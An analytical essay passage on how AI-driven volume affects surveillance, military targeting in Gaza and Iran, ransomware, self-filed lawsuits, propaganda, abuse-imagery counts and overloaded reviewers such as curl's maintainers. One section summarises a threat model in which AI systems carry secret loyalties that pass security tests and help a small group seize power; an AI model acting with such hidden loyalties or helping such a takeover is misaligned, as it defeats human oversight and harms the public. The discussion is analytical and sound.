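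The ruling covers location records that the government demands from a company, but not what agencies may do with data they buy or already hold, which has become the main dispute about AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a very large scale. The department said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in it, but that it wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

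The two sides agreed that illegal surveillance was wrong but disagreed about who should set the limits on uses that the law permits. Those uses include a good deal that agencies have never had the staff to do. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to read a month of one person's purchased records. Reading those of a million people would occupy 385 full-time analysts for a year and cost $50 million at the $50 hourly wage that Bankston and Soltani use. At 10 cents a person, a model would do it for $100,000, which an agency could find without asking a legislature for new money.

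Automated reading could also bring many innocent people under suspicion. If 100 people in a million are planning a serious crime, a model that identifies all of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else produces about 10,000 false suspects. An agency with few analysts would never have examined most of these people. Whether they come to harm depends on what the agency does next. A careful second check would clear many of them, but a system that acted on the first result could automatically deny them visas or bank accounts.

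### Target production in Gaza

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel an attack if it would cause excessive civilian harm, but it does not limit the number of targets. Staff time used to limit that number in practice, because intelligence staff had to study images, intercepted calls and other records before proposing each target.

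Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the eleven-day war of 2021, he said, an AI-assisted system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked about half of them. The Guardian later quoted the interview in *'The Gospel'* (2023).

A rate of 100 targets a day would make 36,500 a year, or 730 times the old figure, but this comparison exaggerates the change in bombing. According to the same Guardian report, Israel struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in the 51-day war of 2014. Finding that many at 50 a year would have taken at least a century, so Kochavi's lower figure must cover only some of the targets the military used. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, roughly four times the 2014 rate. AI cannot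 account for the whole increase, because the military's orders had also changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October. But a long list of targets allowed the bombing to continue at that rate, whereas in earlier wars the air force had sometimes run short.

It is harder to establish how long people spend reviewing each target. For *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on their likely links to armed groups and, at its peak, marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

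One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or a year's work for seven people at the hours Bankston and Soltani assume. An army with a large intelligence corps could therefore have done the longer check. If the officers' account is accurate, the short review was a choice about speed and not simply the result of a staff shortage. At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, although the military did not attack everyone on it.

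The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and the military has not published its records, so outsiders cannot check how long a typical review took. A rule requiring independent examination also does not establish how thorough the examinations were in the first weeks of the war.

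### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The US military's targeting system, Maven, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage. The current version, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps commanders match them with weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that an army corps using Maven in exercises used about 20 people to match the targeting output of the 2003 American operation in Iraq, which had used more than 2,000.

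The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces hit over 1,000 targets within a day, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare target lists weeks ahead and many officers can work in parallel, so the pace of strikes alone does not show how long anyone spent considering each target or how good the review was.

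One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press accounts, based on American officials, that attribute the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much trust in AI. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir denies there is any evidence against its software. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

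These explanations can all be partly true. Old records can cause a disaster without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps. But if the error rate stays the same, 20 times as many strikes a day mean 20 times as many mistaken ones. A larger staff would also give more people a chance to notice that a building had become a school. Whether that would have saved the children in Minab depends on why nobody acted on the warnings.

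The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven or a person proposed the school as a target, how old the relevant image was, or how long anyone spent checking it. A human may well have approved the strike, as Amodei's general description implies, but approval is a safeguard only if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

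### The need for willing staff

People who carry out surveillance or select targets can also object to the work. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, signed a public letter refusing to take part in operations against Palestinians. They said the unit collected private information about innocent people and used it to pressure them into becoming informants. A year earlier, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, had given journalists documents about the agency's bulk collection of phone records.

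The chance that somebody refuses or leaks rises quickly with the number of people involved. If each person has a probability p of doing so, and they decide independently, then:

chance that nobody in a group of n refuses or leaks = (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or speaking out, a group of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of staying silent and obedient, while a group of 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. In reality, people do not decide independently. Leaders select loyal staff and frighten the rest, which makes each person less likely to refuse or speak out, but one public refusal can encourage others.

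The need for willing staff did not prevent mass surveillance in East Germany, but it made surveillance very expensive and left the government dependent on a great many people. In 1989 the secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and some 189,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces held back, and the government fell within weeks.

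Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that pass their security tests and later act for whoever secretly controls them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattacks until the group was strong enough to take over.

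The argument depends on AI that can do nearly all the work that soldiers and officials now do, including physical work. AI did far less than that in the campaigns in Gaza and Iran, where crews still flew and maintained the aircraft, loaded the bombs and moved the fuel, and commanders still had to give orders. A government that wants to detain the people its software identifies also still needs police, guards and, in most countries, judges. The people who are still needed may even gain influence as other limits disappear, because a few hundred mechanics can ground an air force even if it no longer needs 2,000 target analysts.

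But many of the remaining staff know too little to object to a particular act. A mechanic who arms an aircraft does not see the intelligence file on its target, and a pilot may have only coordinates. The analysts who used to assemble that file were best able to notice that a building was a school or that a suspect was innocent. Cutting a targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 can therefore greatly weaken the check, even if the army hardly shrinks.

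Some of the power to refuse has passed to the companies that supply the models, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates. A supplier can withhold its model from every user in a government at once, which no individual analyst could do. But the government then has to replace only one supplier, and it can also run an open-weight model on its own computers.

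## What has happened to volume where it has been counted

Armies and intelligence agencies seldom publish how many people they track or target. Courts, child-protection charities and security companies do publish counts, and several cover the years before and after language models became widely available. But many include only activity that involves AI, which can increase while the total amount of harmful activity stays the same.

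Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in one year, 100 of them with AI, and the next year they carry out 189 with AI. If they would have made the 89 additional AI-enabled attacks anyway without AI, this is substitution, and the total is still 1,000. If all 89 are extra, the activity has expanded, and the total is 1,089. AI-enabled attacks rise by 89 per cent in both cases, so that figure alone does not show whether the total has grown.

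Anyone who also knows how AI's share of all attacks changed can work out the total:

new total ÷ old total = growth in AI-enabled attacks × (old AI share ÷ new AI share)

In the example, the volume involving AI grew by a factor of 1.89. If AI's share of the total rose from 10 to 18.9 per cent over the same period, the total did not change. If the share rose only to 15 per cent, the total grew by 26 per cent. Even a count of the total needs a baseline, because the total may already have been growing before AI arrived.

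### AI-enabled attacks and ransomware

*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found 89 per cent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. We cannot tell from this figure whether the total number of attacks grew without also knowing AI's share of attacks in each year. The category also seems to include every attack by an adversary that uses AI, even attacks made without it. If so, a gang that starts writing its emails with AI would raise the count without attacking more often. CrowdStrike's researchers found that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods. They judged that LameHug, a Russian espionage program that uses a language model when it runs, was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware.

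A second figure made headlines in October 2026, when CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* that they all worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Because the survey included only victims, it cannot show whether the number of victims has grown.

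The 84 per cent is also hard to interpret. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, two smaller figures add up to it. 40 per cent of respondents reported an AI-based attack, and 44 per cent said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI systems. A criminal who takes over a company's AI agent has not necessarily used AI to do it. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* gives a far lower share, but it covers all malicious breaches and only those in Britain.

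In Semperis's surveys, the share of victims who had suffered more than one attack fell from 73 per cent in 2025 to 69 per cent in 2026. The number of victims may still have grown.

Several companies try to count all ransomware attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. Malwarebytes found an 8 per cent rise in 2025, according to CIO Dive. BlackFog found 49 per cent more publicly disclosed attacks and 37 per cent more undisclosed ones, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *AI-driven ransomware attacks surge, most go unreported* (2026). It counted undisclosed attacks using leak sites, where gangs name their victims. KELA recorded 7,549 victims, up 45 per cent, according to Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats*.

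Leak sites are an imperfect measure of attacks because gangs use them mainly to shame victims who have not paid. The number of names listed therefore depends on how many victims pay as well as how many are attacked. According to Semperis, the share of victims who paid fell from 78 per cent in its 2024 survey to 69 per cent in 2025, so the share who did not pay rose from 22 to 31 per cent. If that held everywhere, leak sites would have listed about 41 per cent more names with no increase in attacks.

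But IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that the consultancies S-RM and FGS Global, drawing on more than 800 incidents, found that the share of victims who paid rose from 14 to 24 per cent in 2025. If so, the share who refused fell from 86 to 76 per cent, and 37 per cent more names on leak sites would imply about 55 per cent more attacks. The leak-site data are therefore consistent with either no growth in attacks or growth of more than half, depending on which survey is more accurate.

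S-RM and FGS Global also counted 67 active ransomware groups, 16 per cent more than a year earlier. AI may have helped newcomers start, but gangs also split and change their names.

Sources agree more widely that attacks have improved. In a Proofpoint survey, 65 per cent of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective, though they were largely guessing, since they cannot tell from a well-written email who or what wrote it. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, whom Greenberg quotes, said AI had not fundamentally changed ransomware but had "materially improved" the attacks that lead to it. Sophos (2026), another security company, likewise concluded that AI speeds up familiar operations and found limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

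AI has clearly increased the volume of one security activity, the lawful search for software flaws. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes a system from Palo Alto Networks that spent two months searching the code of almost 4,000 open-source projects. It confirmed about 14,000 flaws, nearly all of them previously unreported. These are weaknesses that somebody could exploit, not attacks.

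### Lawsuits without lawyers

A civil case in a US federal court begins with a complaint, which sets out what the defendant did and why it was unlawful. Drafting one is difficult without legal training, but a chatbot can now do it in minutes. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines what happened to the number of people who sue without a lawyer. Such suits are mostly lawful, and many are worthwhile. Because the courts record every case, whether or not AI was involved, these suits are the best-measured example of what people do when drafting becomes quick and easy.

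The study covers about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. It compares cases filed before and after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civil filings per quarter | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |
| Filings by plaintiffs without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Filings by plaintiffs with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |
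| Share of plaintiffs without a lawyer | 11.33% | 16.94% | +5.61 points |

The change barely showed in the total number of filings. Some of it may be substitution, if people who would once have hired a lawyer now use a chatbot. But filings with a lawyer fell by 1,017 a quarter, while those without one rose by 2,271, so even if all the lost cases were refiled without a lawyer, they would explain less than half of the increase. Cohen-Sasson found no clear sign of such a shift. In civil rights cases, filings rose both with and without lawyers, and in "other statutory" cases, the decline in filings with lawyers began before ChatGPT.

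The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. After ChatGPT's release it rose by about 3 points a year, reaching 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, so the averages in the table understate the most recent level. The growth sped up without a clear jump at the release itself. People adopt new tools gradually, so one would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but any other cause that has gained strength since late 2022 would produce the same pattern.

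Changes in the mix of cases explain part of the rise. Calculated from the raw figures, the odds of a plaintiff having no lawyer were about 1.6 times as high after the release as before it. After Cohen-Sasson adjusted for case type and court district, they were 1.36 times as high. A further adjustment for the pandemic made little difference.

The increase was also uneven. In civil rights cases the share without a lawyer rose from 28 to 36 per cent, and in other statutory cases from 11 to 20 per cent. In intellectual property cases it rose by only 0.14 percentage points, and in social security and immigration cases it fell. Cohen-Sasson suggests that technical fields such as intellectual property may still be too specialised for people to handle with a general chatbot. If so, the work of drafting was not what limited filings without a lawyer in those fields.

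#### What the complaints look like

Court records do not show who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson analysed the text of 12,842 complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers in the two categories with the largest increases. The study flagged a complaint as likely AI-drafted if it scored highly on a combination of three features: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before 2022 also fit this description, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share and estimated that 13.9 per cent of the later complaints not written on standard court forms showed signs of AI drafting.

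The suits that show signs of AI are too few to account for the whole increase. The additional suits make up about 35 per cent of all suits now filed without a lawyer. If 13.9 per cent of suits filed without a lawyer show signs of AI, and nobody would have filed them without it, they explain about two fifths of the growth. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases. The rest of the growth may come from people who used AI in ways that leave no trace, for example to find out that they had a claim, or from causes unrelated to AI.

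The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 for other complaints from the same period. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged ones and 53.6 per cent of the rest. Plaintiffs rarely won in either group, and the difference between the groups was too small to be meaningful. Many recent cases are still open, and weak cases tend to end first, so the dismissal rates may change.

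New cases attracted by easier drafting could explain the higher dismissal rate. People with strong claims had reason to sue even when it was hard, so the new cases should be weaker on average. Cohen-Sasson offers two other explanations: chatbots may supply citations where a court wants specific facts, and they may lead users to overrate their chances. The study cannot separate these effects. A dismissal also does not mean that the plaintiff abused the system, and more people win if more people sue and the success rate stays about the same.

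In 79.4 per cent of the flagged complaints, the plaintiff had not appeared before in the study's sample, compared with 70.2 per cent of the other complaints. Some of these new plaintiffs may have sued elsewhere. Even so, this differs from the surge in applications to the National Institutes of Health, where a few heavy users caused the trouble. The new plaintiffs were not especially poor. Among all plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who had the filing fee waived fell from 42 to 36 per cent.

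### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. It filled its pages with other people's news stories, apparently to make its false stories look credible. One false story, which accused Ukraine's president of buying luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media accounts and some members of the US Congress.

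On 20 September 2023 the operators switched from copying articles to rewriting them with an OpenAI language model. Researchers could date the switch because the published text sometimes included the model's notes about its instructions. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the slowdown as their baseline. Using the slow months would have made the increase look even larger.

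AI probably increased the operators' output mainly by giving them more source material to use. Copying an article already took very little work, but when the operators could only copy, they needed articles that already had the right slant, which limited them to a few partisan sites. With AI, they could take a story from Fox News or a Russian-language state outlet and have the model translate it or change its tone. They also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

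The new sources brought a wider range of subjects. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measure averages how many topics each article mixes, so it is an imperfect guide to the variety of the whole site, but the change in sources also suggests that variety increased. The site also published more about guns and crime, and this increase remained after Wack and colleagues allowed for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

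Quality did not fall as volume rose. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones and the site just as credible. But because attention is limited, the extra articles may not have brought extra readers.

The study covers only DC Weekly, with no comparison site that went without AI. Wack and colleagues accept that the operators may have made other changes when they adopted AI, such as hiring staff. The study also does not count the rest of the Russian network's output. If the operation moved people to DC Weekly from other sites, its total output grew by less than the site's. But after the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the operation quickly set up several similar sites, so the method did spread.

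### Synthetic images of child sexual abuse

In *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, reported a 26,362 per cent rise in AI-generated videos of such abuse. Its other figures for the same period give a very different impression of the growth.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
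|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 | 265 times as many |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | 2.5 times as many |
| AI-generated images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| All confirmed reports, with or without AI | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |

The first and last rows appear in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), the second in IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the third in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which gives the 2025 total and the percentage rise. The total number of AI-generated items that analysts found grew only modestly, and together the figures imply that the number of AI-generated still images fell by about a third. Much of the increase in video may therefore come from a switch from still images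 to video, which became possible once video models were good enough.

AI material also accounts for very little of the record total for 2025. Confirmed reports of all kinds rose by 20,300, and reports containing realistic AI material rose by 298. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI made up 1 per cent of the criminal images the charity recorded that year. It also made up about 5 per cent of the 63,682 videos in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

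A count of files is a poor measure of harm because the material became more severe as it moved to video. About 65 per cent of the AI videos were category A, the most extreme category under British law, compared with 23 per cent of AI still images and 15 per cent of other still images. Much of the material also depicts real children, including known victims of past abuse.

Growth then appears to have accelerated. An IWF news item of 5 October 2026, listed beside the charity's *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year* (2026), reports that the IWF found more AI imagery in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That is more than twice the average rate for 2025. An increase this large is harder to attribute to a change of format, although it may partly reflect where analysts looked. The counts can also be too low. The IWF notes that AI images used to have a recognisable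 polish but that by 2025 many looked like ordinary photographs, so analysts may now record some of them as real.

#### When the reporting changes

In the United States, technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC says it received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The problem therefore appears to have grown more than twentyfold between 2024 and 2025.

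Most of that growth came from one company checking its own data. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon, which had scanned the material it was collecting to train AI models. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that Amazon said none of its 380,000 reports from the first half of the year concerned AI-generated material. The company had found existing images of real victims. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that Amazon marked the reports as AI-related because the reporting form has only one box for generative AI. Companies tick the same box whether they found old abuse images in their training data or their model produced new ones.

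Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. That is 2.7 times the total for 2024, but that total may include other kinds of reports, so the true growth rate is unknown. Most of the 182,000 may be attempts, since NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* puts the number of reports of users who generated or possessed such material at just over 7,000. If a company blocks a request and reports it, the report is counted even though no image was made.

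New legal duties can have the same effect as a new scan. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 per cent in 2025, and NCMEC attributes this largely to a 2024 law that required companies to report it for the first time. Some of NCMEC's other numbers depend less on what companies choose to report. Since 2023 it has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated material and labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated. It also follows cases in which schoolchildren used "nudify" apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates from ordinary photographs. These children are new offenders, because few of them could have faked such a picture by hand, but NCMEC gives no total for them.

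### Comparing the counts

| | Cost that AI lowered | Change in volume | Change in quality | Who was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits without a lawyer | Drafting a complaint | +55%, though all civil suits rose only 3% | More citations, more dismissals | Many first-time plaintiffs |
| Propaganda site | Rewriting, translating and selecting stories | 2.4 times as many articles | Equally persuasive | Nobody, as far as is known |
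| AI abuse imagery found by the IWF | Producing images and video | +14% in 2025, then a much faster rise | More video and more extreme content | Unknown, but includes schoolchildren |
| Ransomware | Phishing and other preparation | Between +8% and +49%, depending on the count | More effective, according to victims | 16% more active groups, for unclear reasons |

The court filings are the strongest evidence of expansion, because they come from a complete record with a long and nearly flat baseline. The propaganda study has a precise date for the change but covers only one site. The ransomware totals cover the right activity but differ too much to show how fast it grew, and none of them isolates the effect of AI.

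Even the clear increases are small compared with the fall in the price of AI, as expected when AI reduces only part of the money and effort an activity takes. A chatbot can draft a complaint for almost nothing, but the plaintiff still has to pay the filing fee or have it waived, meet deadlines and answer the other side's lawyers. At an elasticity of 1, a fall of about 35 per cent in the total burden of suing, counting both money and effort, would produce a 55 per cent rise in suits. Nobody has measured that burden, but a reduction of roughly a third is plausible for someone who used to find the drafting the hardest part.

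Who was responsible for an increase affects whether monitoring would detect it. An agency watching known Russian propaganda outlets could have seen DC Weekly's output rise, but one watching only people with a record of filing lawsuits would have missed most of the complaints that show signs of AI. Police who watched only known offenders would likewise miss the schoolchildren.

Nearly all these counts end in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and the models that have since surpassed it at hacking. The 2025 ransomware totals can therefore serve as a baseline for judging the effect of such models, but they provide no evidence about that effect.

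## What happens to review and defence when volume grows

Somebody has to read every extra lawsuit, patent application or software flaw report, and the number of qualified readers seldom grows as fast as the workload. An institution that falls behind may keep issuing decisions at its usual pace while its staff check less of what they approve. Higher volume also defeats some defences against attack but does not affect others.

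### The capacity condition

Hiroki Naito, a researcher at a Japanese instrument company, expressed the limit on review as an inequality in *Flow-by-Flow*:

volume × reviewer time per item ≤ review capacity

Reviewer time here means the time a proper check takes, not the time a hurried reviewer actually spends. Suppose a licensing office receives 1,000 applications a month, each needs an hour, and the reviewers have 1,000 hours. Two per cent of applications contain a serious error, and a full review catches 80 per cent of those errors. Then the number of applications triples while the staff stays the same. The reviewers can check a third of the applications properly or give each one 20 minutes. If the share of errors they catch falls in proportion, from 80 to about 27 per cent, the figures change like this:

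| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reviewer time available for each | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Applications with an error | 20 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 16 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 44 |

The office now misses 11 times as many errors, but its records show 16 errors caught, the same as before. When the share of errors caught falls in proportion to the time available for each application, the number caught depends only on how many hours the reviewers work. A manager who divided the errors caught by the number of applications would wrongly conclude that the error rate had dropped by two thirds.

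Detection may fall more slowly than this. Obvious errors take little time to find, and experienced reviewers can often tell which applications deserve a close look. An office can also keep its standards and let the queue grow. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, which found that examination took longer when the office had more work on hand at the time of filing.

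More accurate AI may not save reviewers much time. Naito divides their work into recognising what kind of statement an item makes, judging it, and acting on the judgement, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. Greater accuracy mainly reduces the judging. If more items pass, there is also more follow-up work.

### Compound growth against linear growth

*Flow-by-Flow* then asks how long an office with spare capacity can last. The load is volume times reviewer time per item. If it grows at a compound rate g while the office adds the same number of staff each year, then after t years:

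load = initial load × (1 + g)^t

capacity = initial capacity × (1 + a × t)

Here a is the number of staff added each year as a share of the original staff. The load eventually overtakes capacity, however small g is, because compound growth adds a larger amount each year while steady hiring adds the same amount. With no hiring, multiplying capacity by k delays this by ln k ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity adds 2.6 years before the load exceeds it, and doubling capacity again adds only another 2.6. A permanent 95 per cent cut in the load has the same effect as multiplying capacity by 20, and adds 11.4 years. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs can keep up for 2.6 years without hiring, or 3.9 years if it adds a tenth of its original staff each year. Halving the growth rate to 15 per cent would help more than that hiring, because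 the office could then keep up for 5 years with no new staff.

The arithmetic is sound, but Naito calls the capacity condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and no institution has yet supplied the measurements needed to turn it into a forecast. In the median run of the paper's simulation, the load overtakes capacity after five years. Naito chose the ranges of growth rates for the simulation rather than estimating them from data.

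The assumption of compound growth is the most doubtful. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of more than two million scientific preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 24 and 89 per cent, depending on their field and background. Naito acknowledges that each author gets this increase only once. Total output grows for some years as more authors adopt the tools, but this growth stops once everyone has them. If AI doubles the number of papers and then has no further effect, doubling the number of reviewers solves the problem permanently.

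Naito also assumes that better tools give a fixed-size boost to what each reviewer can do, but this could be wrong. If the tools kept improving at the same compound rate as the load grows, review would never fall behind.

### Less time for each patent

Patent offices provide evidence that reviewers with less time do worse work. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), whose study *Flow-by-Flow* summarises, studied American examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Examiners should normally improve with experience, so shorter hours are a plausible cause, though promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work.

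A patent office's workload can rise suddenly. Applicants in Japan filed 30,507 applications in November 2025 and 82,188 in December, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The trade publication Nikkei xTECH linked the surge to AI tools that make drafting cheaper, though the monthly totals do not show which applicants used them.

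The surge did not last. The Japan Patent Office's statistical bulletin, *特許出願等統計速報* (2026), gives 20,776 applications for January and 22,502 for February, both within 3 per cent of the figure a year earlier. December's total was about 51,600 higher than the previous December's, slightly more than the increase for the whole of 2025. The other eleven months together therefore showed no growth, and a model of steady compound growth describes the increase badly.

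A burst can still cause a long delay. The extra applications amount to about two months of normal intake, so an office with 10 per cent of its capacity to spare would need about 20 months to examine them all. It may not have to examine them all, because applicants in Japan must request examination separately, within three years of filing. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the fee as 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen for each claim. Cheap drafting does not reduce that fee, so many of the December applications may never reach an examiner. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* reports little change in how long applicants wait for a first response, but the surge came in the last month of the year it covers.

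Cheaper drafting has not produced a surge everywhere. American patent applications fell 9 per cent in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019, according to IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). These applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so the drop may partly reflect decisions companies made in 2023 and 2024.

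### Bug reports at curl

The best-documented case of reviewers struggling with AI-assisted submissions is curl, an open-source project whose software transfers data over the internet and runs on perhaps 30 billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it. Anyone may report a security flaw, and until early 2026 the project paid rewards for real ones.

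During 2025 people submitted many AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Some described functions that were not in the code and included invented evidence of a crash. LWN, a news site about free software, lists the remedies Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming deterred some, but not enough.

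The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its security reports to a different website. Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again* that the move was a mistake. In March the team returned to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws privately, but did not bring back the rewards.

Report quality then improved sharply. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises an earlier post of his, about 15 to 16 per cent of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who were guessing for money, but AI models also became much better at finding flaws in the same months, so the two effects are hard to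 separate.

The number of reports kept rising without the rewards. By May, the team was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). In October, it received about ten a day over a weekend and the days that followed, according to his *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026.

The better reports also take longer to handle. In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that each one takes hours to days. Somebody has to understand the claim, reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. The team also has to find out when a confirmed vulnerability entered the code and write a public advisory. Both terms on the left of Naito's inequality have therefore risen. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time.

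Those slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, engineers would have needed 1,780 hours to assess them, before repairing anything. That time would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The curl team first coped by working longer hours. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, wrote in May that he was working more than ever and worried about his colleagues. His *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes a larger change in October, when the team began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that volunteers could help assess and fix them. Only reports at the two highest severity levels stay private. Stenberg concedes that public handling gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before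 users receive the fix. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and it now limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at once.

In Stenberg's accounts, the overload appeared as exhaustion, a backlog and a somewhat riskier procedure. Nothing in them suggests that the team began accepting reports with little scrutiny, as an overloaded office would in Naito's model. The model leaves out overtime, which can increase capacity for a while, and people who care about their work will work longer hours before they lower their standards.

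The flood of reports also did some good. Stenberg points out that each real flaw the team fixes makes curl better, and that the flaws were there before anyone reported them. In May he wrote that nobody had found a vulnerability in curl above medium severity since 2023.

### Which defences volume defeats

Reviewers are one kind of defence, and they fail partly because they run out of time. A defence that never tires can also fail under volume if each attempt has a small chance of getting past it. If that chance is q and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

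chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)^n

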